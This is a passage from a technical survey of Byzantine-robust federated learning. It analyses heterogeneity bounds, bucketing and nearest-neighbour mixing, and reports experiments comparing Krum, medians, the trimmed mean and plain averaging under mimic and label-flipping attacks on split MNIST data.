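For convex losses, an operator can derive a valid G and B from the shape of the loss instead of comparing clients. Suppose that Q satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition with constant μ, and that each client's gradient changes by at most L_max times the distance moved. Allouah and colleagues show that (G,B)-dissimilarity then holds with

B² = 2L_max/μ − 1,

and with G² equal to twice the mean squared length of the honest gradients at the optimum, θ*.

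The argument compares each client's gradient at θ with its gradient at θ*. For a convex loss, the squared difference is at most 2L_max times the amount by which the loss at θ exceeds its tangent at θ*. The honest gradients at θ* sum to zero, so averaging over clients cancels the tangents' slopes and leaves a bound of 2L_max(Q(θ) − Q*). The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition bounds this in turn by (L_max/μ)‖∇Q(θ)‖². Converting the differences back into gradients introduces a factor of two.

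The ratio L_max/μ is large when a problem is ill-conditioned, meaning that the loss curves much more steeply in some directions than in others. If the ratio is 1, the lowest possible value, the formula gives B² = 1 and a breakdown point of 1/3. A ratio of 10 gives B² = 19 and a breakdown point of 1/21. A ratio of 100 gives a breakdown point of 1/201, so the formula cannot support a guarantee against even one malicious client among 100.

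Such ratios arise easily. Suppose clients predict house prices from floor area, with a standard deviation of 50 square metres, and number of bathrooms, with a standard deviation of 1. If the two inputs are uncorrelated and have mean zero, the curvatures are 2,500 and 1, so the breakdown point is 1 in 5,001. Dividing each input by its standard deviation reduces the ratio to 1 if the clients' inputs are alike, so an operator can sometimes improve the guarantee considerably by agreeing on units with the clients before training.

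A poor ratio does not prove that a system is vulnerable, because the formula gives a sufficient value of B², and a much smaller value may also suffice. If clients have identical data, B = 0 no matter how ill-conditioned the problem is. In the two-client regression, μ is 1/2 and L_max is 1, so the formula gives B² = 3, although B² = 1 is enough.

A real aggregation rule also needs a small κ. For robust gradient descent, Allouah and colleagues derive an error bound from the same quantities if κ(3L_max/μ − 1) is at most 1. With the trimmed mean and one malicious client among 100, L_max/μ can be as high as 5.7. With ten malicious clients, it would have to be at most 0.73, which is impossible because the ratio is never below 1. The derivation does not apply to neural networks, because their losses are not convex, so an operator who trains one has to justify G and B in some other way.

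### Bucketing

Some methods make the updates more alike before aggregating them. In bucketing, which Karimireddy and colleagues proposed, the server randomly shuffles the n updates, divides them into buckets of s, averages each bucket and applies an ordinary rule such as the median to the averages.

This helps when no single client represents the whole group. In an earlier example, 50 honest clients send −1, another 50 send 1, and one malicious client sends 1, which moves the median from 0 to 1. With buckets of two, about half the buckets contain one −1 and one 1, so they average to 0. The median of the 51 bucket averages is then almost certainly 0.

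Averaging s updates divides the variance between honest buckets by s. But one malicious update contaminates its whole bucket, so the proportion of contaminated inputs can be up to s times as large. With 10 malicious clients among 100 and buckets of two, up to 10 of the 50 buckets (20%) are contaminated. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* that buckets of two can lower a rule's tolerance from half of the clients to a quarter if every malicious update lands in a different bucket.

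Karimireddy and colleagues therefore choose the largest s that keeps the contaminated share within the underlying rule's limit. In their analysis, that limit is just under a half for either median and just under a quarter for Krum. When a tenth of the clients are malicious, they would use buckets of four for the medians and two for Krum. With three malicious clients among ten, even buckets of two would push the contaminated share above both limits, so bucketing cannot help.

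With a suitable bucket size s, bucketing limits the squared error of Krum and the geometric median to at most order f/n times the honest variance, which is the best possible order. The convergence theorem still assumes the uniform bound G² or, for large models, the condition with G = 0. Bucketing reduces the harm that heterogeneity causes at a given G, but it does not change G or remove the error floor. The error bound holds on average over the random shuffle, so the error for a particular shuffle can exceed it.

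### Nearest neighbour mixing

Nearest neighbour mixing, in which the server averages each update with its nearest neighbours, needs no shuffle. In the example with −1 and 1, each average covers n − f = 100 of the 101 updates, leaving out one of those farthest away. Each −1 becomes the average of fifty −1s and fifty 1s, which is 0. Each 1 becomes the average of forty-nine −1s and fifty-one 1s, which is 0.02. The median is now 0.02 instead of 1.

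The proof in *Fixing by Mixing* compares an honest client's neighbours with the set of all honest clients. Both sets have n − f members, so at most f members of either are missing from the other, and only those updates can make the two averages differ. A malicious update that replaces an honest one among the neighbours cannot be very far away, because the neighbours are the nearest updates. Allouah and colleagues conclude that, on average over the honest clients, the squared distance from a mixed update to the original honest mean is at most 8f/(n − f) times the original variance. This bound covers both the remaining spread of the mixed honest updates and any shift in their mean.

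According to Wang and colleagues, mixing improves the proven bound only if f/n is below κ/(8 + 9κ), where κ is the original rule's coefficient. This limit is always less than 1/9, and it is 1/17 when κ = 1. Mixing also requires the server to compare all pairs of updates, so its computation grows with the square of the number of clients, while the median's grows linearly.

*Fixing by Mixing* keeps the uniform bound. *Robust Distributed Learning* later applied its mixing method under (G,B)-dissimilarity. There, the method gives an error floor of the best possible order but does not reach the best possible breakdown point. With one malicious client among 100, the median with mixing has a guarantee for B² up to 2.4, compared with 0.24 without mixing and 98 for a rule with the smallest possible κ.

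Neither method resolves the ambiguity in the ten-client example. Mixing leaves the seven 0s unchanged and turns each 10 into 4.29, the average of three 10s and four 0s. The median and the trimmed mean still return 0, which is wrong by 4.29 if the clients that sent 10 are honest.

### Proposals from 2026

Several recent methods allow for heterogeneous clients, but most still assume a limit on how much the clients differ. Wang and colleagues propose a rule that starts from an estimate of the honest mean, ignores updates farther from it than a threshold, moves the estimate towards the rest and repeats. They developed it because centred clipping shortens distant updates but still lets them pull the result in their direction. Their premise is stronger than the usual uniform bound because it limits how far any honest gradient may be from the mean, rather than the average squared distance.

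The threshold in their robustness theorem depends on the honest variance and on the distance from the current estimate to the honest mean. With these values, the rule would return 0 in the first ten-client case and 3 in the second. Its error in each case would be below 2.14, the limit for any rule that uses only the messages. But a server does not know the honest variance, and in this example knowing it would be enough to tell which explanation is true. Wang and colleagues give a method for estimating the threshold from the updates, but that estimate is subject to the same ambiguity.

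Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (*Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, 2026) keep the premise of (G,B)-dissimilarity but drop the premise that every client reports in every round. If a fifth of a large population is malicious and the server samples ten clients per round, malicious clients form a majority of the sample in about 0.6% of rounds. This is almost certain to happen at least once in 1,000 rounds, and no rule that uses only the sampled updates can withstand a malicious majority. Their server instead stores each client's latest momentum, shrinks the stored values as they age, and aggregates all n of them each round, so malicious clients are a minority of the inputs whenever they are a minority of all clients. Stored momentum approximates a client's current gradient if the model moves slowly and the client has reported recently.

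A third proposal, *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), has clients learn only part of the model together. The shared part turns an input into a list of useful features, and a personal part, the head, turns those features into a prediction. For example, schools that predict exam scores can learn together which features of a pupil matter, while each school learns its own weights for them. In every round, each client fits its head to its own data, computes a gradient for the shared part on a separate batch and sends the momentum of that gradient to the server. The server combines the momentums with an (f,κ)-robust rule. The heads never leave the clients, so attackers can damage honest clients' heads only through the shared part.

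This avoids the difficulty in the ten-client example, because each client can keep its own mean and the server does not have to choose one for all. The theorem of Toso and colleagues assumes neither a uniform bound nor (G,B)-dissimilarity, and its error bound contains no permanent term for heterogeneity. As the shared part approaches the correct one, honest clients' gradients for it become more alike, apart from errors that shrink with more data or more rounds.

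The theorem replaces those premises with others. The most important is that a single shared part exists from which every honest client can predict its labels with a suitable head, up to zero-mean noise. This premise fails if a children's hospital and a nursing home need different features. Training must also start and stay close to the correct shared part, the honest clients' data must be varied enough to identify that part, and κ must be below a limit that depends on the problem.

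The theorem also requires a lot of data from each client. One of its error terms is proportional to κ times the ratio of shared parameters to examples in a client's batch. With a million shared parameters and 500 examples per client, that ratio is 2,000, and adding clients does not reduce it. The proof also assumes that each honest client draws new, independent batches in every round, but a phone or a hospital usually has to reuse its data. Toso and colleagues describe the separate batches as a device for the proof and suggest that in practice a client can divide or resample one dataset.

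## Experiments with strongly different clients

Researchers usually create strong heterogeneity by sorting a standard image dataset by label and giving each client a slice, so that one client holds only zeros and another only ones. Most of the experiments below do this, or a milder random version of it, with MNIST handwritten digits and 10 to 25 clients. Several robust rules perform badly on such data even when every client is honest.

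### Accuracy without an attacker

In their paper on bucketing, Karimireddy and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with 24 honest clients. They removed examples so that each digit was about half as common as the one before, then sorted the rest by digit and divided them equally among the clients. The test set had the same imbalance. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

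| Rule | Shuffled data | Split by digit | Split by digit, buckets of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.7 |
| Krum | 98.0 | 89.9 | 93.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7 | 80.4 | 95.6 |
| Geometric median | 98.6 | 82.6 | 97.3 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.8 |

An accuracy of 80% or 90% is very poor on such an uneven test set, where a model that recognised only the three most common digits would score about 87.5%, and one that recognised only two would score 75%. Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that the models trained with Krum and the two medians had learned just the two or three most common digits. If the test set had equal numbers of each digit, such a model would score 20% to 30%. The paper does not make clear whether the shuffled data were equally imbalanced. If they were not, some of the drop comes from the imbalance rather than the split.

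The split gives the most common digit to about 12 of the 24 clients, the next to 6 and the third to 3. The last three clients hold the other seven digits. A classifier computes a score for each digit. A client that holds sevens pushes the score for seven up, while every client without sevens pushes it down. A plain average balances the few strong upward pushes against the many weak downward ones. The median takes its value from the majority, so the upward pushes have almost no effect. Krum fails because it returns a single client's update, and no client's data represent the whole. To learn every digit, it would have to select each honest client about equally often.

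Centred clipping did as well as plain averaging, but this is weak evidence that it protects the model, because it returns exactly the plain average when every update is within a chosen radius (here 10) of the method's reference point.

Buckets of two recovered much of the lost accuracy, though perhaps not on the rarest digits. The four rarest digits make up about 1.5% of the test set, so a model with 97.3% accuracy could still misclassify every example of them.

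Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) report a test without the imbalance in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*. They trained a small neural network on MNIST with ten clients, and drew each client's mix of digits from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter β. At β = 5 the clients' mixes are fairly similar, while at β = 0.01 almost all the examples of a digit tend to go to one client. They set the rules to tolerate one malicious client, but all ten clients were honest in the runs without an attack. In those runs, the accuracy of the trimmed mean fell from 94.3% to 80.1% as β fell from 5 to 0.01, while plain averaging stayed between 94.1% and 94.7%.

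The trimmed mean discards only the highest and lowest of the ten values for each parameter. Even this does harm if one client holds all the sevens, because that client's value is often the extreme one and is discarded. Centred clipping fell to 91.6%, and FABA and LFighter both fell to 86.8%. FABA repeatedly removes the update farthest from the average of the rest. LFighter groups the updates into clusters and discards the cluster that looks poisoned.

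An operator who sets f̂ above the true number of malicious clients therefore gives up performance for protection that the system does not need. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) also finds, in both theory and experiments, that a rule set to tolerate more malicious clients can perform worse when there are fewer of them, or none. But setting f̂ too low removes the guarantee.

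### Attackers who copy an honest client

The mimic attack, in which malicious clients send copies of an honest client's update, exploits the same weakness. Karimireddy and colleagues tested it with 20 honest and 5 malicious clients on MNIST, this time with equal numbers of each digit. In the split data, each honest client held roughly half of the examples of one digit. The attackers spent about one pass over the data finding the direction in which honest updates varied most, then copied a client whose updates lay far out in that direction. Training was shorter than in the first experiment, so even the best accuracies are lower.

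| Rule | Shuffled data | Split by digit | Split by digit, buckets of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 93.2 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 90.4 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.8 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 92.9 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 93.2 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

Krum suffers most because of how it scores updates. The copied client and its five imitators send identical updates, so each has five neighbours at distance zero. This lowers their scores, and Krum tends to select the same update repeatedly. On shuffled data that update would be about as good as any other, but on split data it comes from a client that has examples of only one digit.

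Krum also did badly against malicious clients that trained on wrong labels. In a run with 20 clients, it selected malicious updates almost every time. The malicious clients could use the whole training set, so their updates were probably more alike than those of honest clients, which had different digits. Larger buckets spread the selection more evenly.

Plain averaging did best on the split data because the attack can shift the average only slightly. The copied client's weight rises from 1 in 20 to 6 in 25, and the other 19 honest clients keep most of their influence.

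### Failure beyond a quarter

*Robust Distributed Learning* tested how many malicious clients robust rules can withstand in practice. Allouah and colleagues split a tenth of MNIST among ten honest clients, one digit each, and added between one and nine malicious clients that reversed the sign of their gradients. They trained a logistic regression model for 500 steps, with the server applying nearest neighbour mixing and then Krum, the trimmed mean, the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median.

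All four combinations failed once malicious clients made up more than a quarter of the total. The exact threshold is unknown because adding a fourth malicious client raised their share from 23% (3 of 13) to 29% (4 of 14). Allouah and colleagues see the result as confirming that strong heterogeneity lowers the breakdown point below one half. It is consistent with their theory, in which a breakdown point of exactly a quarter would correspond to B² = 2. But under the theory no algorithm can give a guarantee beyond the breakdown point, whereas the experiment shows only that four related methods failed. A different method might have worked, and the same four might have failed at a smaller share of malicious clients under a stronger attack than sign flipping.

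The threshold also depends on the learning problem. In a least-squares regression with three malicious clients and seven honest ones that each held one data point, the trimmed mean with mixing trained successfully despite 30% of the clients being malicious. The test used four attacks: sign flipping, mimicry, and two in which malicious clients hide their updates within the spread of the honest ones. In one of these, inner product manipulation, they send the honest average multiplied by a negative number, often one of small magnitude. In the other, "a little is enough", they send the honest average shifted by a small multiple of the honest standard deviation.

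Allouah and colleagues used the same regression task, with 20 honest clients, when they compared the bound with training, as described earlier. The bound agreed with the measured error when up to a quarter of the clients were malicious. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because they measured the robustness coefficient κ instead of using a proven value. They took κ to be the largest ratio of squared error to honest variance in any round under the four attacks. A fifth attack could produce a larger κ and so a higher bound.

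A proven coefficient would not have given a usable bound. Under the condition on L_max/μ given earlier, the plotted formula holds only if κ is at most 0.5. The proven coefficient for the trimmed mean with mixing is already 0.53 with one malicious client among 21, and it rises with the number of malicious clients. The theorem with proven coefficients therefore covers none of the runs in the comparison.

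### When the plain average wins

A plain average fails completely if one client can send any vector. Peng and colleagues consider a weaker attacker, a poisoned client that follows the training procedure exactly but has some or all of its examples mislabelled. Their example is a secure email system in which hostile users mark spam as legitimate but cannot alter the software that computes the updates.

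The attacker's influence is then limited. In softmax regression, a linear classifier for several classes, the gradient on one example is at most twice as long as the input vector, whatever the example's label. Let A be the largest distance between a poisoned client's exact gradient and the honest average, and let δ be the fraction of poisoned clients. The plain average of all the gradients differs from the honest average by δ times the average displacement of the poisoned gradients from it, so the error is at most δA.

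The error of a robust rule depends instead on how much the honest clients differ. Let ξ be the largest distance between any honest client's gradient and the honest average. Peng and colleagues call a rule ρ-robust if its error is at most ρξ, and prove that ρ cannot be below δ/(1 − 2δ) when δ is at most a third. With one poisoned client among ten, the plain average has an error of at most 0.1A, while the best guarantee for any robust rule is 0.125ξ. For the trimmed mean in a large model, they prove a bound of 1.125ξ. If A is no larger than ξ, plain averaging has the better guarantee.

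When clients hold similar data, ξ is small and a robust rule has the advantage. When each client holds one class, honest gradients differ about as much as poisoned ones do, and Peng and colleagues measured similar values of A and ξ. They also prove that when A is at most ξ, no algorithm that treats all clients alike can improve on the order of the plain average's error.

The next table gives the percentage accuracies of their small neural network on MNIST, with nine honest clients and one that changed every label b to 9 − b.

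| β | Plain average | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.2 | 94.0 | 94.1 | 94.3 | 92.7 |
| 0.1 | 83.3 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 80.5 |
| 0.05 | 85.7 | 89.5 | 93.8 | 93.7 | 81.1 |
| 0.03 | 83.1 | 81.5 | 74.4 | 94.0 | 75.1 |
| 0.01 | 85.1 | 82.8 | 77.3 | 81.6 | 72.6 |

Peng and colleagues tested 36 combinations of β and flipping probability, and plain averaging beat the trimmed mean in all of them. It beat every robust rule only at β = 0.01. At β = 0.1, FABA and LFighter beat it by 11 points. At β = 0.01, plain averaging reached 85.1% accuracy with a fully poisoned client, while the trimmed mean reached 80.1% with no poisoning, so using the trimmed mean reduced accuracy more than the attack did.

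Tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, gave similar results. When each client held only one class, plain averaging did best and the trimmed mean failed. Plain averaging generally still did best on such data when two or three of the ten clients were poisoned.

The test set somewhat favours plain averaging. When ten clients hold one digit each and one is poisoned, no honest client has the poisoned client's digit. A model that fitted the honest clients' data perfectly would still misclassify about a tenth of the test set. If the poisoned client flips only some of its labels, a rule that keeps its update, as plain averaging does, also keeps the contribution of the only correctly labelled examples of that digit.

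### Poisoned data and arbitrary messages

Boudou and colleagues proved that, under robust rules, arbitrary messages can make a model more sensitive to individual training examples than poisoned data can. They checked this with 15 clients, 1 to 7 of them malicious, on a one-parameter problem designed to be as hard as possible. The server averaged the n − f updates that varied least. For poisoned data, the measured gap between training loss and loss on new data closely matched their upper bound.

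When malicious clients could send arbitrary messages, an attack tailored to the rule produced a much larger gap for every number of malicious clients. The attackers watched the honest updates and kept their own just within the range that the rule would select. The gap was larger even when fewer than a third of the clients were malicious, but it is an open question whether the difference in that case is only a constant factor.

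To rely on the weaker threat model, an operator has to enforce it. Boudou and colleagues suggest using zero-knowledge proofs. With these cryptographic proofs, a client could show that it computed its update from a dataset fixed in advance, without revealing the data. This would rule out arbitrary messages but not false labels. Without a control of this kind, the results of Peng and colleagues do not apply.

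### What a list of attacks can establish

A robustness theorem covers every message that malicious clients could send, while an experiment covers only the attacks that researchers tried. The accuracy measured under any one attack is therefore only an upper limit on the accuracy that a rule would retain under the worst attack. Experiments can refute a claim of robustness with a single failure, but they cannot prove one. Surviving nine attacks also does not give a probability of surviving a tenth, because an attacker does not choose at random from published attacks.

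The mimic results show how much a test suite's results can depend on a single attack. The mimic attack reduced Krum to 37.3% on split data, and no test suite could have included it before Karimireddy and colleagues devised it. A benchmark consisting only of that attack would rank plain averaging first, although plain averaging has no protection against a large false update.

An attack's settings also matter, and flipping the most labels does not always do the most damage. In the experiments of Peng and colleagues at β = 0.03, LFighter reached 94.0% when the poisoned client flipped all its labels, but 83.1% when it flipped 80% of them. With no flipped labels it reached 85.2%, so the full attack appeared to improve the model, and a test that used only that attack would have missed the lower results. A likely explanation is that LFighter removes a fully poisoned client because it stands out,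 but in the other cases removes honest clients with unusual data.

Many benchmarks fix the attack settings in advance. Karimireddy and colleagues, for example, used a multiplier of 0.1 for the inner product manipulation attack and shifted updates by about 0.25 standard deviations for the "a little is enough" attack. An attacker who knows the aggregation rule can instead search for the values that harm it most.

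*Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) tests more combinations, pairing nine attacks with fourteen aggregation rules, including the plain mean and an ideal reference, on data sorted by label. It compares training methods by their worst-case accuracy, which is a better summary than an average over attacks because a real attacker can choose the most damaging one. However, an attack outside the nine tested could lower accuracy further.

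Reported improvements can also be specific to one attack. In March 2026, Bolatov and colleagues tested their method of rescaling the aggregated momentum on heterogeneous MNIST data, with Krum and both medians. Under bit flipping, an attack that reverses gradients, it reached about 86% accuracy, compared with 76.5% to 78.8% for the baseline and 81.8% for a variant called Baseline-Decay. Under label flipping and the mimic attack, all the methods performed about equally well, at 88% to 96%. Even under bit flipping, one of the baseline's averages has a standard deviation of 11.7 points over three runs, which is larger than the improvement. The new method varied by at most 0.2 points, so its gain in consistency is clearer than its gain in accuracy.

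Stronger tests would adapt the attack to the rule and to the honest updates in each round, as Boudou and colleagues did. They would also report accuracy for each class or client, since an overall figure can hide a digit that the model never learned. Such tests are more likely to reveal a weakness, but they cannot establish a worst-case claim, because a search that finds no damaging attack may have missed one.

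### Synthetic splits and real clients

Giving each client one digit is more extreme than most real differences between clients. A hospital may see more of some diseases than others, but it rarely sees only one. The 37.3% for Krum is therefore not a forecast of how it would perform in practice. The Dirichlet splits are more informative because they show how accuracy changes as the differences grow, but no β is known to match a particular group of hospitals.

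In other respects, the synthetic problems are too easy. Sorting by label changes which digits a client has, but not what the digits look like or how they are labeled. Real hospitals use different scanners and may label the same scan differently. As noted earlier, such differences in labeling keep G above zero however large the model is.

How researchers distribute the data can also make an attack less harmful to the honest clients. Karimireddy and colleagues divided the whole training set among the honest clients and gave the malicious ones access to a copy, so the attack removed no information. But if an attacker takes over the only hospital that treats a rare disease, the honest clients have no data on that disease, and no aggregation rule can restore it.

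These experiments are also small, with a few dozen clients at most. The clients usually hold equal amounts of data and report in every round, and typically between 10% and 30% of them are malicious. Peng and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Shejwalkar and colleagues of poisoning attacks on production federated systems, which considered malicious shares below 0.1% and also found plain averaging to be robust. With so few attackers, the accuracy a robust rule loses when nobody attacks may matter more than the accuracy it saves under attack. Which matters more depends on how much the real clients differ and how many of them an attacker could control, and neither can be determined from results on sorted digits.

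## Measuring heterogeneity when some clients may lie

An operator who wants to know how much the honest clients of a real system differ has to measure it from the messages clients send, because the server has no other information about them. In the earlier ten-client example, the same messages fit an honest variance of 0 and one of 24.5, so a test that uses only the messages gives the same result in both cases. If the test certifies that the honest variance is below 12, the true variance may still be 24.5, and if it doesn't, the honest clients may agree perfectly.

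### What a test can promise

Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms*, study a similar problem for a single dataset with unreliable labels. Their algorithm learns to separate two classes with a flat boundary. It relies on a premise called Massart noise, under which each label flips independently with a probability that may vary between examples but stays below one half. The algorithm either rejects the data or accepts them and outputs a classifier, and it must meet two requirements:

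- Soundness: whenever it accepts, the classifier's error rate is very probably close to the best achievable, wherever the data came from.
- Completeness: if the data satisfy the premises, it very probably accepts.

Acceptance guarantees the conclusion that the premise was meant to support, which is what a user needs, but the premise itself may still be false. Goel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for flip probabilities that stay a fixed amount below one half. They also show that checking a premise can be much harder than using it. If every label is a fair coin flip, learning is trivial because all classifiers are equally good. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can test for this case, because none can distinguish coin flips from certain data with a hidden pattern.

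With malicious clients, the server lacks information that more computing time cannot supply. In the ten-client example, a complete test would have to accept the seven 0s and three 10s, because the honest clients may be identical. Whatever number the server then outputs could be wrong by at least 2.14, so no test can be both complete under attack and sound for a smaller error. A test can achieve a weaker form of completeness, which requires it to accept when the honest clients are similar and nobody attacks.

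### A bracket for the honest variance

The definition of (f,κ)-robustness covers every group of n − f clients because any of these groups might be the honest one. The same reasoning suggests a test of heterogeneity among the honest clients. If f clients are malicious, the honest clients form one of these groups, so their variance lies between the smallest and largest variance of any such group. These bounds are deduced from the definition, not quoted from a paper. They require f to be correct but assume nothing about how the data arose.

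Suppose ten clients send the values 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 90, and f = 3. Any of the 120 groups of seven could be the honest clients, so the honest variance could be anywhere from 400 to about 1,135. Seven neighbouring values, such as 0 to 60, give the smallest variance, and leaving out 30, 40 and 50 gives the largest.

The next table shows how malicious clients can affect the bracket. The seven honest clients always send 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, so the true variance is 400.

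| Three malicious clients send | Smallest variance | Largest variance |
|---|---|---|
| 70, 80 and 90 | 400 | 1,135 |
| 15 each | 71 | 442 |
| 30 each | 78 | 400 |
| 1,000,000 each | 400 | about 245 billion |

Malicious clients can widen the bracket, but they cannot make it exclude the true value. They can raise the upper end without limit. They cannot push the lower end below 71 here, because every group of seven contains at least four honest clients, and the four honest values closest together are always consecutive when sorted.

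If at most f clients are malicious, the lower end can show that a declared bound on the honest variance is too small. For example, if an operator has declared a variance of at most 300 and the messages are 0 to 90, that bound and f = 3 cannot both be right, because no group of seven has a variance below 400. If four clients are malicious, the honest ones might be those that sent 0 to 50, whose variance of 292 is within the bound. The messages cannot determine f either, since malicious clients can follow the protocol exactly, as they do in a proof in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*. If fewer than f clients are malicious, the lower end remains valid, and the upper end may be too low, by at most 5% in this example.

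The upper end can confirm a bound on the honest variance, but a single malicious client can prevent this. If all ten messages lie between 0 and 1, the honest variance must be at most 0.25. If one client sends a million instead, the upper end becomes too large to confirm that bound.

### The cost of the search

Checking every group is practical for ten clients but, as with MDA, not for 100 with 10 malicious. Two approximations are much cheaper. For the upper end, the server adds up the squared distances of all n updates from their plain average and divides by n − f:

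largest variance ≤ (1/(n − f)) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖².

This bound holds because adding updates to a group never reduces the group's total squared distance from its average. For values from 0 to 90, the bound is 1,179 instead of 1,135. It is at most (n − 1)/(n − f − 1) times the exact upper end, which is a factor of 1.11 for 100 clients with f = 10.

For the lower end, the server can use Krum's scores. Let s be the smallest sum of squared distances from any client's update to its n − f − 1 nearest neighbours, which is the winning score in the version of Krum that leaves out f vectors. In a group of n − f updates with variance V, the squared distances from a member to the others add up to 2(n − f)V on average, so at least one member has a score no higher than that. It follows that

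smallest variance ≥ s/(2(n − f)).

In the example, s is 2,800 and the formula gives 200, half the exact value. It never gives less than half the exact value. The server needs only the distances between pairs of updates, and 100 clients have 4,950 such distances.

An approximate search for the best group cannot replace these formulas. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that learns a weight for each client. With suitable settings, the weights must exclude f clients and count the rest equally, so the method searches over exactly the groups of size n − f. It looks for a group with a low training loss, and its weight update takes time at most quadratic in the number of clients. A similar search for low variance might find a group with a variance of 500 but miss one with a variance of 300, so it could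 not refute a declared bound of 400. The paper's method also relies on the losses that clients report, which a malicious client can invent.

### Bounding the error of one round

The server can also bound the distance between its aggregate and the honest average in a given round. The squared error is at most κ times the honest variance, and so at most κ times the upper end of the bracket. This bound can be very loose. For the trimmed mean with ten clients and f = 3, the proven κ is 7.875, and on the messages 0 to 90 the bound allows an error as large as 95, which is more than the range of the messages.

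The server can get a tighter bound by comparing the aggregate directly with the possible honest averages. The honest average is the average of some group of seven, so it lies between 30, the average of 0 to 60, and 60, the average of 30 to 90. The trimmed mean returns 45, so its error is at most 15. In a model with many parameters, the server can repeat this for each one by averaging the n − f smallest values and then the n − f largest. Summing the squares of these error bounds gives a bound on the total squared error. This adds little computation, because the median and the trimmed mean already require sorting the values. With 100 clients, f = 10 and normally distributed updates, the direct method bounds the trimmed mean's error at about 0.2 standard deviations when nobody attacks, compared with nearly 1 for the bound using κ.

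An operator could discard any round in which this bound exceeds a chosen limit. This check would prevent malicious clients from getting a bad round accepted, but a single client could stop the training by sending enormous values in every round, so that every round is discarded.

Clipping reduces this problem. If the protocol requires honest clients to clip each example's gradient to a length of at most C, the server can exclude any client that sends a longer update, because that client must have broken the protocol. If 10 of the 100 remaining clients are malicious, even the plain average is at most 0.2C from the honest average, however much the clients' data differ. Peng and colleagues use the same argument for poisoned data, and here it is applied to arbitrary messages of limited length. The guarantee is weak late in training, when the honest average may be shorter than 0.2C. Clipping also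 introduces the bias described earlier.

### Models that training visits

The premise of (G,B)-dissimilarity covers every possible model, so no finite set of measurements can establish it. But the convergence proof of Allouah and colleagues applies the condition only at the models θ₀, θ₁, … that training passes through, and so does the proof by Ruan and colleagues for stochastic gradients without momentum. The second proof's central lemma bounds the spread of the honest messages at the current model, and the later steps add up these bounds round by round.

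The argument does not even require a condition on each visited model, because the final bound involves only an average over rounds. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) centers its analysis on this average. If one round in 1,000 has ten times the usual variance, the average rises by less than 1%.

A log of the training run could therefore replace the premise. Let Eₜ be the server's bound on the aggregation error in round t, computed as in the previous section. For clients that send exact gradients and a server that takes steps of size 1/L, the inequality for a single step in the earlier proof gives

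(1/T) Σₜ ‖∇Q(θₜ)‖² ≤ (1/T) Σₜ Eₜ² + 2L(Q(θ₀) − Q*)/T.

The inequality does not contain G, B or κ. It still requires that the loss is L-smooth, that f is correct and that every honest client reports in every round. It also contains the honest clients' initial loss, which the server can bound by averaging the n − f highest losses that clients report. This too is deduced from published proofs, and nobody appears to have tested how small Eₜ is in practice.

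The log supports a claim only about the finished run it records. Before training, the operator does not know which models the run will pass through, and malicious clients can influence this. Even after a rehearsal with simulated attacks, a real attacker who behaves differently can steer training to models on which honest clients disagree more than they did in the rehearsal. The operator can therefore decide after training whether to deploy the model, but cannot guarantee beforehand that it will be worth deploying.

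### Estimating G and B in advance

Allouah and colleagues estimated G and B for a classifier of handwritten digits with ten honest clients. They trained the model without malicious clients to find its optimum, set every parameter of a second model to 10,000, and placed 101 evenly spaced models on the line between the two. At each one, they computed the variance of the clients' gradients and the squared length of the average gradient. For each of 100 values of B², they found the smallest G² that satisfied the condition at all 101 models, and they kept the pair with the lowest error bound.

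The choice of G and B can greatly change the error floor. Suppose the variance is 4 where the average gradient is zero, and 104 where the squared length of the average gradient is 100. With B² = 0, G² must be 104, but with B² = 1 it can be 4. For 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, the error floor with the smallest possible κ then falls from 13 to 0.57. Allouah and colleagues likewise found that the uniform bound gave an extremely large error compared with (G,B)-dissimilarity.

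The paper calls the method a heuristic, and it is weak evidence for a premise. Neighbouring models on the line differ by about 100 in every parameter, so the optimum is probably the only one of the 101 tested models that lies near the path of an ordinary training run. The line also covers only one direction in a space with hundreds of dimensions. A larger variance at any untested model would raise the estimate, so the method can show that a declared pair is too small but not that it is large enough. Choosing the pair with the lowest bound also makes the estimate somewhat optimistic, because it favours values that happen to look good at the tested models.

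A derivation can cover every model at once, though only for simple problems. In the linear regression that Toso and colleagues study, each client has its own true coefficients. With a single input of variance 1, client i's exact gradient is 2(w − wᵢ), where wᵢ is that client's true slope. The variance of the gradients is then four times the variance of the slopes, whatever w is, so B is zero and G depends only on how much the slopes vary. If the slope is the effect of a drug's dose on blood pressure, a doctor may have good reason to believe it varies little between hospitals.

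With finite batches, the clients' inputs differ by chance, which produces a B² that shrinks in inverse proportion to the batch size. Toso and colleagues conclude that large enough batches can satisfy κB² < 1 for any fixed κ. Their result assumes that every honest client's inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1. This assumption excludes the two-client regression described earlier, where B² stays at 1 with G = 0 however much data the clients collect. The proof also requires new data in every round, and they leave reused data, partial participation and a changing set of malicious clients to future work.

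### Pilots with vetted clients

An operator can also measure heterogeneity on clients it has good reason to trust, such as hospitals whose data and software it has inspected. These clients can compute exact gradients at any model the operator chooses, and none of them lies.
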